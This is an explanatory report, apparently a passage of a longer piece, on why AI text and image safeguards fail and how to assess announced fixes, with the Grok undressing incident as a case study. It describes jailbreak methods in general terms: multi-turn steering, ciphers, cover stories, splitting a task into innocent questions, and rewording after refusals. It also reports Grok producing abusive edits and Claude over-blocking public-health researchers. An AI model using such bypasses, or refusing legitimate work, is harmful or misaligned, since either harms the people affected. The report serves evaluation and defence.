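Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells protection for AI models, so it gains when models look unsafe without it, and the 2026 tests examined models without that protection. An earlier round of tests, in November 2025, covered eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that Cisco ran those tests with its own AI Defense tool and found attacks over several messages two to ten times as successful as single-message attacks. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives success rates from about 26% to about 93%. Cisco's commercial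 interest is a reason to want the tests repeated by someone with nothing to sell, but not to dismiss the data, and Cisco did publish the Amazon results, which weaken the simplest argument for buying its product.

Press coverage has made the numbers harder to use. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got biological-weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. The headline also gives success rates that "hit 88%". This is probably the May report's figure for Grok with reasoning off, which covers all subjects, including profanity. Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the story, and quoting 88% as a success rate for weapons questions would require a source that says so.

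### Ten million requests

Lowering the threshold for blocking would help text safeguards miss fewer harmful requests. But harmful requests are rare, so most of the people blocked by even a very accurate classifier will have done nothing wrong.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on only 0.5% of the harmless ones. (These are invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

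- It catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50.
- It blocks 0.5% of 9,999,000 harmless requests, or about 50,000.

Of the roughly 51,000 requests the filter blocks, fewer than 2% are harmful. If the company reviewed 100 of them at random, it would expect to find one or two violations and about 98 harmless requests from customers.

The same classifier would look excellent on a typical test. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it would block 950 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so over 99% of what it blocked would be harmful. The two cases differ only in how common harmful requests are. A company that reports "99% of blocked requests were violations" needs to say whether the figure comes from a balanced test or from real traffic.

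The company could raise the threshold to block fewer harmless requests. If that cut false alarms to 0.05%, the filter would block about 5,000 harmless requests instead of 50,000. But if the share of harmful requests it caught fell to 80%, it would miss 200 of them instead of 50. That trade might be sensible for swearing but reckless for nerve agents, so developers have good reason to set different thresholds for different categories. A fix to one category is therefore weak evidence about the others.

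Some of the 50,000 people are asking about serious matters. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The experts with the best reasons to ask about dangerous germs write requests that closely resemble prohibited ones, so they get far more than their share of false alarms.

Harmful users can reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, a user who tried 14 wordings would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that catches one wording will probably catch its near-copies, but users who learn from each refusal can improve their odds. Limiting repeated attempts, such as by suspending an account after several blocked requests, may therefore prevent more harm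 than another small gain in the classifier's accuracy.

### Layers that miss the same things

Companies respond to these problems by layering safeguards. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail. But layers often fail on the same requests, which can greatly reduce the benefit of combining them.

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, each layer misses a tenth of the requests that got past the layers before it. The share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

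Now suppose the requests that get past the first layer are also difficult for the others. The second layer misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what remains. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of requests get through, which is 25 out of 1,000 instead of one.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. In the second case, the second layer misses 50 of the 100 requests that got past the first. If it also misses 50 of the 900 that the first layer caught, its overall miss rate is still 10%. An engineer who measured 10% for each of the three layers and multiplied the results would conclude that the system is 25 times safer than it is.

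Layers of text safeguards are likely to miss many of the same attacks. The layers are often language models trained on similar examples, so an unusual cipher may get past all of them. A believable cover story works on any layer that reads it. A user who spreads a harmful task over twenty innocent questions gets past every layer that checks messages one by one, so adding another such layer would not help.

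An additional safeguard helps more if it uses different information from the others. Checking the chatbot's answer helps against coded requests if the answer is in plain language. Software that compares conversations can detect someone assembling a plan in pieces. Account limits don't depend on understanding the text.

When a company announces a new layer that "stops 90% of harmful requests", the figure should refer to requests that got past the old layers. A layer that stops 90% of all harmful requests might stop most of the ones the old layers missed, or almost none of them. Only testing the complete system before and after the change can show how many more requests it stops.

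### How strong a text safeguard can be

Text safeguards can work. In Cisco's tests, between 2% and 4% of single-message attacks succeeded against the five Claude models without any outside filter, even though the researchers had picked many of the messages because they were effective. About 12% of attacks in conversation succeeded against the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, half the rate for the full model. Results varied widely between models released within months of each other, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal and that the worst results were avoidable.

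Developers can also focus on a narrow field. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in January 2025 and has since revised. Its engineers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes which requests in a dangerous field are prohibited and which only sound alarming. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, in different languages and styles, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer.

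This directly addresses unfamiliar wording, because the developer can train on disguised requests before real users try them. The rules also supply examples of harmless questions in the same field, such as ordinary chemistry homework, which should reduce over-blocking. But such a classifier protects only the field its rules cover, so a strong result on chemical weapons would not show that it catches encouragement of self-harm.

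To judge any such system, a reader needs its bypass rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and the extra computing it needs, all measured on the same version. A developer can make any one of these look good by letting another get worse. In the example of 10 million requests, refusing another 0.1% of harmless requests means refusing about 10,000 more of them.

To reduce running costs, a cheap classifier can screen every request and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. If the cheap classifier caught 99% of the 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the better classifier would have to read only about 101,000 requests, roughly 1% of the traffic. It could then let most of the harmless ones through. But it would never see the ten harmful requests that the cheap classifier missed. The second classifier can therefore reduce over-blocking but not misses,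 even though a diagram of the system would show two layers.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. They also said the results described older models, which is a fair objection because the investigators had used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, added that its moderation varies by account and that it considered GAO's paid American accounts lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO may have encountered weaker safeguards on Grok than a free user would.

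OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives overall, including refusals of the requests behind the three responses it had judged unacceptable. GAO did not independently verify this in its report. The replay also used requests that investigators had written in reply to an older model. They changed their approach when that model refused, but replaying saved requests involves no such adjustment when GPT-6 Astra refuses. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.

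## Why safeguards on images fail

Image safeguards often have less information to work with than text safeguards. A text safeguard can read the instructions it is supposed to block, even if it can't tell whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking for them. But whether a picture is prohibited can depend on whether the person in it consented, how old they are, or whether the event it shows ever happened, and the image file contains none of these facts.

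### What a picture leaves out

A typed request describes only part of a picture. The generator invents the rest, including faces, clothes and poses, differently each time. For example, the prompt Mindgard used to get violent pictures from ChatGPT differed only slightly from one for making funny images, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). A text filter finds nothing to block in a request like that.

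A photo also doesn't show whether the person in it consented to an edit. A picture of a woman at her desk looks the same whether she uploaded it herself or a stranger copied it from her profile. The chatbot could ask the user about consent, but a stranger could lie. A company can avoid the question by refusing a type of edit to everyone, which is roughly what X did in January when it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block applied in every country, including for paying users. The rule also stops a swimwear model from making such an edit to her own photo, and it requires software to judge whether the person in a photo is real. When Grok generates images from scratch, X blocks such images of real people only in countries where they are illegal.

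The same picture of a woman in a swimsuit could come from a shop's catalogue or from someone who wants to humiliate a colleague. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) divides the harm of an undressing edit into three parts: the result is sexualised, it looks natural, and people can recognise a particular person in it. A nudity classifier measures only the first. It would also miss most of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, because the people in them weren't nude.

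Some harmful pictures contain nothing that looks harmful. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tests commercial image generators on pictures that present false claims as photographic evidence. A convincing fake picture of a flooded polling station would pass every check for sex or violence but could keep voters at home.

Even people working from written definitions disagree about which images are unsafe. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, labelled almost 13,000 images as safe, unsafe or unclassifiable, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement also varies by subject. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, report that their reviewers' agreement on the same scale was 0.85 for sexual content but 0.61 for hate speech. When a company reports that its filter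 is 90% accurate on hateful images, some of the errors may be on images that its own reviewers would disagree about.

### Guessing an age

Safeguards against sexualised pictures of children depend on the age of the person shown, which software can only estimate. The estimate will often be off by a few years, which matters most when the person is around 18.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to put anyone in swimwear if they look younger than some cut-off. It receives 10,000 photos: 200 of 14-year-olds, 300 of 17-year-olds, 1,500 of 20-year-olds, 2,000 of 24-year-olds and 6,000 of people over 40. Its estimates are right on average but spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about a third of them are wrong by more than three years. (All these numbers are invented.)

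| Cut-off (estimated age) | Minors missed, of 500 | Adults blocked, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 130 | about 420 |
| 21 | about 30 | about 1,260 |
| 25 | about 1 | about 2,690 |

With the cut-off at 18, the chatbot misses more than a quarter of the minors, nearly all of them 17-year-olds who look a little older than they are. Raising it to 21 protects another 100 minors and blocks another 840 adults, or about eight adults for each minor. Raising it again to 25 protects about 29 more minors, but blocks around 50 more adults for each one. Many people would accept even that trade-off for swimwear, but they might not for an edit that only changes the background.

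The adults wrongly turned away are mostly young. With a cut-off of 25, the chatbot turns away 95% of 20-year-olds and almost nobody over 40. The software's errors can also differ between ethnic groups. If it overestimates ages in one group by two years, a cut-off of 21 protects children in that group only as well as a cut-off of 19 would without that error.

The company in this example could move its cut-off from 18 to 21 and truthfully announce that it had reduced missed minors by about three-quarters, even though its age estimates would be no better. The announcement would also have to include the third column of the table for readers to see what had changed.

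Nobody could draw up such a table for people invented by an image generator, because they have no true age to compare with the estimate. A user's claim that a character is 25 doesn't change how old she looks. A rule for fictional figures therefore has to be about apparent age, and the only way to test it is to compare the software's estimates with those of human reviewers, who will sometimes disagree.

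### Faults before the picture exists

The check on an image request often uses software built for ordinary text. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested how well such software identifies prohibited image requests. Three tools averaged between 55% and 65% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI's moderation tool averaged 62%, yet it ranked requests well. Given one prohibited and one harmless request, it would score the prohibited one higher about 91% of the time. Its default threshold was wrong for image requests, but a threshold that caught 95% of the prohibited requests would also have flagged about 40% of the harmless ones.

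The next check has nothing to find in an uploaded photo of a clothed adult, so some researchers have tried to protect photos in advance by adding invisible noise meant to spoil later edits. Qiwei and colleagues tested four of these methods against undressing edits. They used 648 computer-generated adults to avoid processing real people's pictures, and scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means the edits produced nothing sexualised.

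The best method scored 0.951 when the attacker edited exactly the area the defender had planned for, but as low as 0.283 when the attacker edited a somewhat larger area. Defenders can't know in advance which area an attacker will edit. All the attacks used one old open model, so no one can predict from these scores how a protected photo would fare with Grok.

The four methods had looked better in earlier tests because those tests used harmless edits, such as a new background, and the usual metrics, which measure how much the noise changes the edited picture's pixels. Qiwei and colleagues found that those metrics had almost no correlation with whether the result showed nudity. A company could make the same mistake by reporting a better score on a test that never included the edits people complained about.

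The next step, in which a language model rewrites the request, can prevent many prohibited pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares a standard mode with a "thinking" mode that reasons about the request before making the picture. OpenAI gave both modes the same 3,112 requests, written to provoke prohibited pictures, and repeated some of them in thinking mode to get more data. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the pictures made in standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training the model to turn prohibited requests into acceptable ones.

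An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so removing abusive images from its training data reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A model that has learned adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children may still be able to combine the two. OpenAI is suitably cautious in saying that it used classifiers to "prevent or reduce" abusive material in the training data for Images 2.5.

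Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested how often image models produce prohibited pictures when their external filters are switched off. They had a language model turn news captions into prohibited requests and sent these to five image models that anyone can download. People then labelled 1,500 of the pictures. Requests for gore succeeded 89.2% of the time and requests for sexual images 47.6%.

The rate for sexual requests ranged from 32% for Stable Diffusion XL to 66% for FLUX.1-dev, a mainstream model. Two models that hobbyists had retrained and marketed as capable of adult content scored 50% and 54%. Each rate is based on only 50 pictures, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Stable Diffusion XL's low rate may reflect poor prompt-following rather than better safety training, because it also scored worst of the five models at following the original, harmless captions.

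### Checking the finished picture

The classifier that examines the finished picture doesn't have to guess what a request will produce. It still misses a lot. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three widely available tools on their 1,500 labelled pictures, flagging anything that scored above 0.5. The published percentages imply that about 184 of the pictures were sexual, which gives these approximate counts:

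| Tool | Sexual pictures caught, of 184 | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 130 | 71 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 56 | 1 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 37 | about 330 |

OpenAI's tool was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed 70% of the sexual pictures. Amazon's caught more than twice as many, but it also raised many more false alarms. ShieldGemma did no better than chance.

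OpenAI's tool could have caught more with a lower threshold. It ranked a random sexual picture above a random non-sexual one 92% of the time, so many of the sexual pictures it missed must have scored below 0.5 but still higher than most harmless ones. It ranked self-harm pictures even better but caught only 15% of them, so a lower threshold would have helped there too. It caught 4% of hate speech, and a new threshold wouldn't change that because the tool doesn't score images for hate. A company that announces a fix may have moved a threshold or trained the classifier to detect something new, and moving a threshold takes far less work.

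These results may overstate the tools' failures, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted mildly sexual pictures as unsafe, and a developer might have meant its tool to allow them. But only 23 of the 119 sexual pictures that came from sexual requests were mild, so this can't explain most of the OpenAI tool's misses. That tool is the free one for outside developers, not the monitor inside ChatGPT.

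The same performance sounds much better when it is reported as overall agreement with people. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgements of 400 generated images, and the best of them, which it calls the Moderation API, agreed with people on 89.2%. A tool can score that high and still miss most sexual pictures. OpenAI's tool missed 70% of the sexual pictures among the 1,500 above, but it agreed with people about sexual content on 91% of the full set, because most of the pictures weren't sexual and it correctly didn't flag them. A tool that never flagged anything would have scored 88%.

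When researchers use a classifier to compare image generators, its blind spots also distort the results. By the human labels, FLUX.1-dev produced sexual images about as often as AbsoluteReality, one of the two hobbyist models, or more often. But across all the images from sexual requests, OpenAI's tool flagged 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's and 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's. Someone who relied on the tool alone would have concluded that FLUX.1-dev was four times safer. Perhaps AbsoluteReality's images were more explicit and the tool mainly flags explicit images.

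Image safeguards fail partly because many classifiers were trained on photographs. Qu and colleagues found that three tools were worse at recognising sexual content in AI-generated images than in real ones, and traced many of the misses to artistic styles and to pictures arranged in a grid. They then made 153 altered versions of 17 photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly, and accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger. One classifier, trained only on AI-generated images, did better on those than on photographs. Developers can fix such gaps with better training data, but the next generator may produce pictures that look different again.

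Stable Diffusion came with an early, narrow image filter in 2022. The filter converted each picture into a list of numbers and blocked the picture if those numbers were close to the ones for any of 17 preset concepts, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), though Qu and colleagues count 20. Researchers had found ways to defeat it by the end of that year, and people who ran the model on their own computers could turn it off. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the filter agreed with human reviewers on only 59% of images. Today's commercial systems work differently, so this filter's failures are poor evidence about them.

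OpenAI released its specialised classifier for child abuse images on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Business Standard reports OpenAI's claims that the classifier could cut the number of images people have to review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones, and that the images it flags are about twice as likely to be abusive. The second claim follows from the first. For example, if the old tool flagged 100 images, 36 of them abusive, and the new tool finds the same 36 among 52, the abusive share rises from 36% to 69%.

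According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the new classifier's alerts on images from real use. This is a gain for the reviewers, who have to look at the pictures, but the figure doesn't measure how many abusive images both the old and new tools missed.

### OpenAI's figures for its own checks

The Images 2.0 card is unusual because it gives separate percentages for the check on the request and the check on the picture. Both are percentages of the prohibited pictures the generator produced in OpenAI's test.

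| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures produced | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode the picture check missed 12.7% of the pictures and the request check missed 22.8%. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 2.9%, but both missed 3.9%. In thinking mode the two figures are 12.1% and 12.5%. The checks therefore fail on largely different pictures, probably because one analyzes text and the other analyzes an image.

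Users were about equally likely to receive a prohibited picture in thinking mode (27 of 3,112 requests, or 0.87%) and in the other mode (58 of 6,944, or 0.84%), even though the filters missed 12.5% of prohibited pictures in thinking mode and only 3.9% in the other. The rewriting in thinking mode had probably already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving the filters with the subtle ones. A filter's catch rate can fall because another part of the system has improved, so it is better to ask for the share of all requests that end in a prohibited picture.

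An AI model also decided which pictures counted as prohibited, by taking the consensus of ten judgements per picture. Any prohibited picture the model failed to recognise is missing from the table. This matters most if the model and the safeguards miss the same kinds of picture. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with human reviewers.

Such figures can mislead when the test changes. In the September card for Images 2.5, OpenAI ran both the new Sunburst model and the old model through a new test, and the new model had the lower failure rate, 1.09% against 1.64%. The old model's rate in April was 0.87%, but comparing that with Sunburst's 1.09% would wrongly suggest that the new model was worse, because the April figure came from before the test changed.

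Even that improvement is uncertain. For sexual requests, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. These percentages fit a set of 193 requests, of which four produced a prohibited picture with the old model and one with the new. OpenAI states that none of the differences in prohibited pictures shown to users was statistically significant.

### From a photo to a video

Many systems can now turn a still picture into a short video. The photo and the first second of the video may both be harmless, so checking only those can miss harmful content later in the clip. A safeguard has to examine frames throughout the video, and a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand and its errors were independent, it would flag about 21% of harmless clips of that length. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold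 that suits single pictures may still block far too many harmless videos. Checking one frame per second would reduce false alarms but could miss brief harmful content.

When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app, it partly avoided the need for software to judge consent by restricting what users could upload. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company restricted uploads of pictures showing photorealistic people and all video uploads, and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors. The upload restrictions also stop users from animating their own photos of people.

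Developers can't add such a restriction to a video model after people have downloaded it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted mentions of ten downloadable video models on Reddit. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 40% of search results on three forums for adult content and 16% on three general ones. Search results are a rough measure of use, and adult content is not necessarily abusive, but the pattern suggests that a few models supply much of this material. The paper also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024.

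### Permissive settings or malicious users

People disagree about how much of the blame for the Grok incident belongs to xAI's design and how much to the users who typed the requests.

Grok's refusals are the best evidence against xAI because they show that Grok could recognize and reject some requests to undress people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites reporting by The Washington Post that Grok usually declined to make nude pictures but agreed to put people in revealing clothes. Either xAI chose nudity as the limit or nobody had considered a stricter one. X's edit button then made pictures of people in revealing clothes easy to request, and the block that X announced in January suggests that a stricter limit had been possible all along.

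Kamachee and colleagues make this argument more broadly by comparing two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered its training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and checked the finished pictures. Other researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Four months after DALL-E 2 came out, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a download. Its training data included pornography, users could remove its filter, and versions of it became standard tools for making such fakes.

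The two releases differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which precaution mattered most. The paper is also about downloadable models, and Grok isn't one. But this makes xAI's position harder to defend, because xAI ran Grok on servers it controlled and could change the safeguards at any time.

One argument in Grok's defence is that it made undressed images of people only when users asked for them. Many of those users knew that the woman in the photo hadn't agreed, and the law can punish them. People can make the same pictures in Photoshop with more effort, and nobody expects Adobe to prevent every misuse. Nor can any image safeguard guarantee prevention. In OpenAI's own tests, prohibited pictures still got through several layers of safeguards.

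That last point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. The number of abusive pictures depends on how many people try to make them and how often they succeed. Users are responsible for trying, though a prominent button and a joke from the owner can encourage them. The company largely controls how often they succeed. If a million people ask for an abusive edit, a company whose system complies half the time produces 500,000 pictures, and one whose system complies 1% of the time produces 10,000. Neither company could prevent every abusive picture, but the first would still be responsible for a great deal of avoidable harm.

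Comparing a chatbot with rival products can help show how much of a failure was avoidable. When Reuters gave the same kind of request to other companies' chatbots, those chatbots refused. If a tester sends the same plain request and photo to several products in the same week and only one complies, preventing that edit was technically possible, and other companies were willing to accept the drawbacks of preventing it. This is strong evidence against a claim that nothing more could have been done.

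A rival's refusal is weaker evidence on other questions. It doesn't show whether Grok complied because of a written rule, a badly placed threshold or a missing check. The rival may also refuse harmless requests, such as those from swimwear shops or people editing their own photos, so a fair comparison has to include them. And a product that refuses a plain request may still comply if the user keeps trying. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* warns that people can misuse Google's and OpenAI's image generators for the same purpose.

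Counting the abusive pictures that turn up online can't replace such a test, because ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures in public as Grok did.

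## What kinds of fix are made

A company that announces a fix for a failure like Grok's may have done anything from blocking a single phrase to switching off image editing. The table lists seven kinds of fix, from narrowest to broadest. The times are rough because companies seldom publish them.

| Fix | Time needed | What it covers | Side effects | What an outsider would see if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
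| Block the reported wording | Minutes to hours | That wording and close copies | Blocks harmless uses of the same words | The reported request fails, but a reworded one may succeed |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Surfaces that use that prompt | Can change unrelated answers | New behaviour in the app, perhaps none on the API |
| Move a threshold | Hours | One category of content, wherever the classifier runs | More over-blocking | More refusals, including of harmless requests that look similar |
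| Add or retrain a classifier | A day to a few weeks | The reported failure and others like it | New false alarms, extra running costs | Reworded requests fail too, while most harmless ones still work |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Every surface that uses the new version | Can change unrelated behaviour | The model refuses even where no filter runs |
| Restrict by payment, place or account | Hours to days | Only the users it shuts out | Harmless users lose the feature too | Different results from different accounts or countries |
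| Switch the feature off | Hours | Everything the feature did on that surface | Nobody can use it | Harmless requests fail as well |

### From one phrase to a whole feature

Blocking the reported wording is quick and easy to mistake for a better fix. If xAI had blocked the word "bikini", the request in a journalist's screenshot would have stopped working, but so would a swimwear shop's legitimate request, and a request for "beachwear" would still have gone through. In January, after Grok had largely stopped answering requests for bikinis, it still produced leotards, which is roughly what a narrow block looks like from outside.

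Companies often edit the system prompt as a temporary fix. In July 2025, critics complained that Grok 4 kept drawing on Elon Musk's opinions when it answered political questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction against this, with a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Such an edit may not apply when other companies use the model through the API, because they write their own system prompts.

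A tester can often tell when a company has only lowered the filter's threshold, because the chatbot also starts refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If it begins to refuse both the shoplifter's question and the shop manager's, the company has probably just lowered the threshold. If it refuses the shoplifter but still answers the manager, the classifier has probably improved.

Retraining the model takes longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. At that rate, a fix that has to wait for the next update may arrive months after the failure. Each update also combined many smaller changes, so the fix may come with unrelated ones. Rolling back to an older version of the model is quicker, but it works only if that version didn't have the fault.

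Restricting a feature by payment, location or account reduces the number of people who can cause the failure but does not improve the safeguard. If nine in ten users lose access to an image editor, the number of abusive pictures may fall by 90%, even though the remaining users succeed in making them as often as before. Switching the feature off is the easiest fix to verify, but a test confirming that it is off does not show what will happen when it returns.

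### Learning from one example

A retrained classifier would be especially useful if it also stopped new versions of the reported bypass. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests how far a defender can achieve this after seeing only a few examples.

Researchers used the same classifier to screen requests to three language models, including GPT-4o, and attacked the models with six kinds of bypass, such as coded requests and gradual steering over several messages. For each kind, they had a language model imitate at least one successful example, making up to 1,000 attempts to write versions that aimed at other prohibited results. They compared five ways of using these imitations and found that further training the classifier on them, mixed with harmless requests, worked best.

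With one example of each kind, this fix cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Against altered versions, such as requests in a code that the examples hadn't used, the factor was more than 15. If a bypass originally worked half the time, similar attacks would work about 0.2% of the time after the fix, and altered versions about 3%. A company that quoted only the first figure would be leaving out attackers who alter their methods.

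Another of the five methods resembles blocking the reported wording. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks and their imitations, and the system rejected any request that matched a pattern. This method also cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its advantage against altered versions of the attacks.

About 12% of similar and altered attacks combined still succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples. Training with the full set of imitations reduced that to about 1.3%.

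The researchers chose the alterations themselves, though, and a real attacker can search the repaired system for attacks it still misses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method might design attacks to get around it. The defender also has to notice the first successful attack. If that attack produces something as dangerous as a workable weapon design, a fix the next day is too late, so the method suits failures that each do limited harm.

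Later work has tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind missing from their training data. The system it proposes detects requests that seem unlike anything in its own training data, then trains on them. It stopped all the test attacks after a median of two updates. Its F1 score on familiar material was then 85%, compared with 80% for a standard classifier updated the same way.

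In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that looks for strange requests can miss harmful ones in ordinary language. They describe a system that also collects requests on new subjects, such as help with gambling, and updates a classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems without engineers taking over. These figures come from people with a stake in the product. The update times also probably exclude the time before anyone notices a failure, because an update starts only after staff have confirmed the failure and gathered at least 30 examples.

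According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic already uses Rapid Response in its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for its more capable models. The same paper shows that attackers can corrupt the data such a system learns from, which is a reason to test each update as well as the original classifier.

### What a fix costs harmless users

A classifier can stop more attacks by refusing more of everything. Peng and colleagues guarded against this by setting the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly in the test.

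But the harmless requests came from real ChatGPT conversations that software had already screened for inappropriate content, so few of them are likely to have looked dangerous. The result is therefore less reassuring for users such as toxicologists, whose legitimate questions can look dangerous, than for people asking for recipes. Ming and colleagues used harder examples for new subjects. When they trained their classifier to catch requests for gambling help, all the harmless examples were also about gambling, and some discouraged it. The classifier therefore had to learn to distinguish the purposes of requests on the same topic.

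When a fix blocks harmless requests, nearly all of them may come from people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons. Suppose users send a million harmless requests, including 2,000 from disease researchers asking about dangerous germs, and a new safeguard blocks half of those 2,000 and no other harmless requests. This raises the overall rate of over-blocking by only 0.1 percentage points, but the researchers no longer get answers to half their questions about these germs.

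The US public-health researchers whom Claude blocked during the hantavirus outbreak were in much the same position. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug developers depend on the answers. OpenAI has instead banned some accounts whose users asked about poisons and biological weapons. A ban doesn't block other biologists' questions, but the banned user may already have got an answer before the ban.

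Over-blocking is part of the evidence about a fix. A company should publish the refusal rate for harmless requests close to the prohibited subject, from before and after the change, because an average over all traffic can hide an increase in these refusals.

### X's measures in January 2026

X and xAI took at least four measures against Grok's sexualised pictures in a little over two weeks. That count excludes X's first official response, on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that in it X threatened to suspend people who used Grok to make illegal content, but announced no change to Grok itself.

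Some of the measures came to light in a letter that the companies' lawyers sent on 6 March, shortly before a Dutch court issued an injunction against them. PPC Land (2026) summarises the letter and the court record, which, together with X's own announcements, give this sequence:

| Date | Measure | Kind of fix | Surfaces, according to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Reject requests for sexualised content involving minors | Filter on the request | Grok inside X, grok.com |
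| 9 January | Limit image requests to paying users | Restriction by payment | Grok's account on X |
| 14 January | Block edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Block on a type of edit | Grok's account on X |
| 20 January | Strengthen safeguards against nude images and edits of existing ones | Not specified | Grok inside X, grok.com |

The court record leaves it less clear whether any of this applied to the separate Grok app for phones.

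X hadn't announced its filter of 4 January, so outsiders had no reason to test this fix. The filter also complicates one of the main baselines, CCDH's sample, which covers 29 December to 8 January. Its 101 sexualised images of children therefore come from both before and after the filter. If CCDH kept the dates, it could compare the two periods, but with so few images only a large change would be distinguishable from chance.

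Despite the restriction to paying users, free users could still reach the same model through grok.com, X and the phone app (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* criticizes X for having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A tester who used only a free account and checked only Grok's public replies on X would have seen what looked like a complete fix.

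On 14 January X made a more precise announcement, promising in a safety team statement quoted by DW that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or similar clothes. TechSpot (2026) soon mentioned reports that users could easily get round the block. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn public photographs of women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the videos on X.

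The Guardian's result shows that Grok could still produce the abuse that X had set out to stop. It doesn't prove that the announced block had failed, because X had promised to block edited images on one account and hadn't mentioned videos. This distinction makes no difference to the women in the photographs, but it matters when judging the announcement, because a block that fails needs repair, while one that works as described but leaves out videos needs to be extended to cover them.

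The change of 20 January is the hardest to assess. xAI's lawyers wrote that it "further restricted" images of real people in sexualised clothing, but a tester can't check that without knowing what Grok allowed on 19 January. The measures also followed each other so closely that any of them could have caused a fall in abusive pictures at the end of the month.

### Three repairs that companies explained

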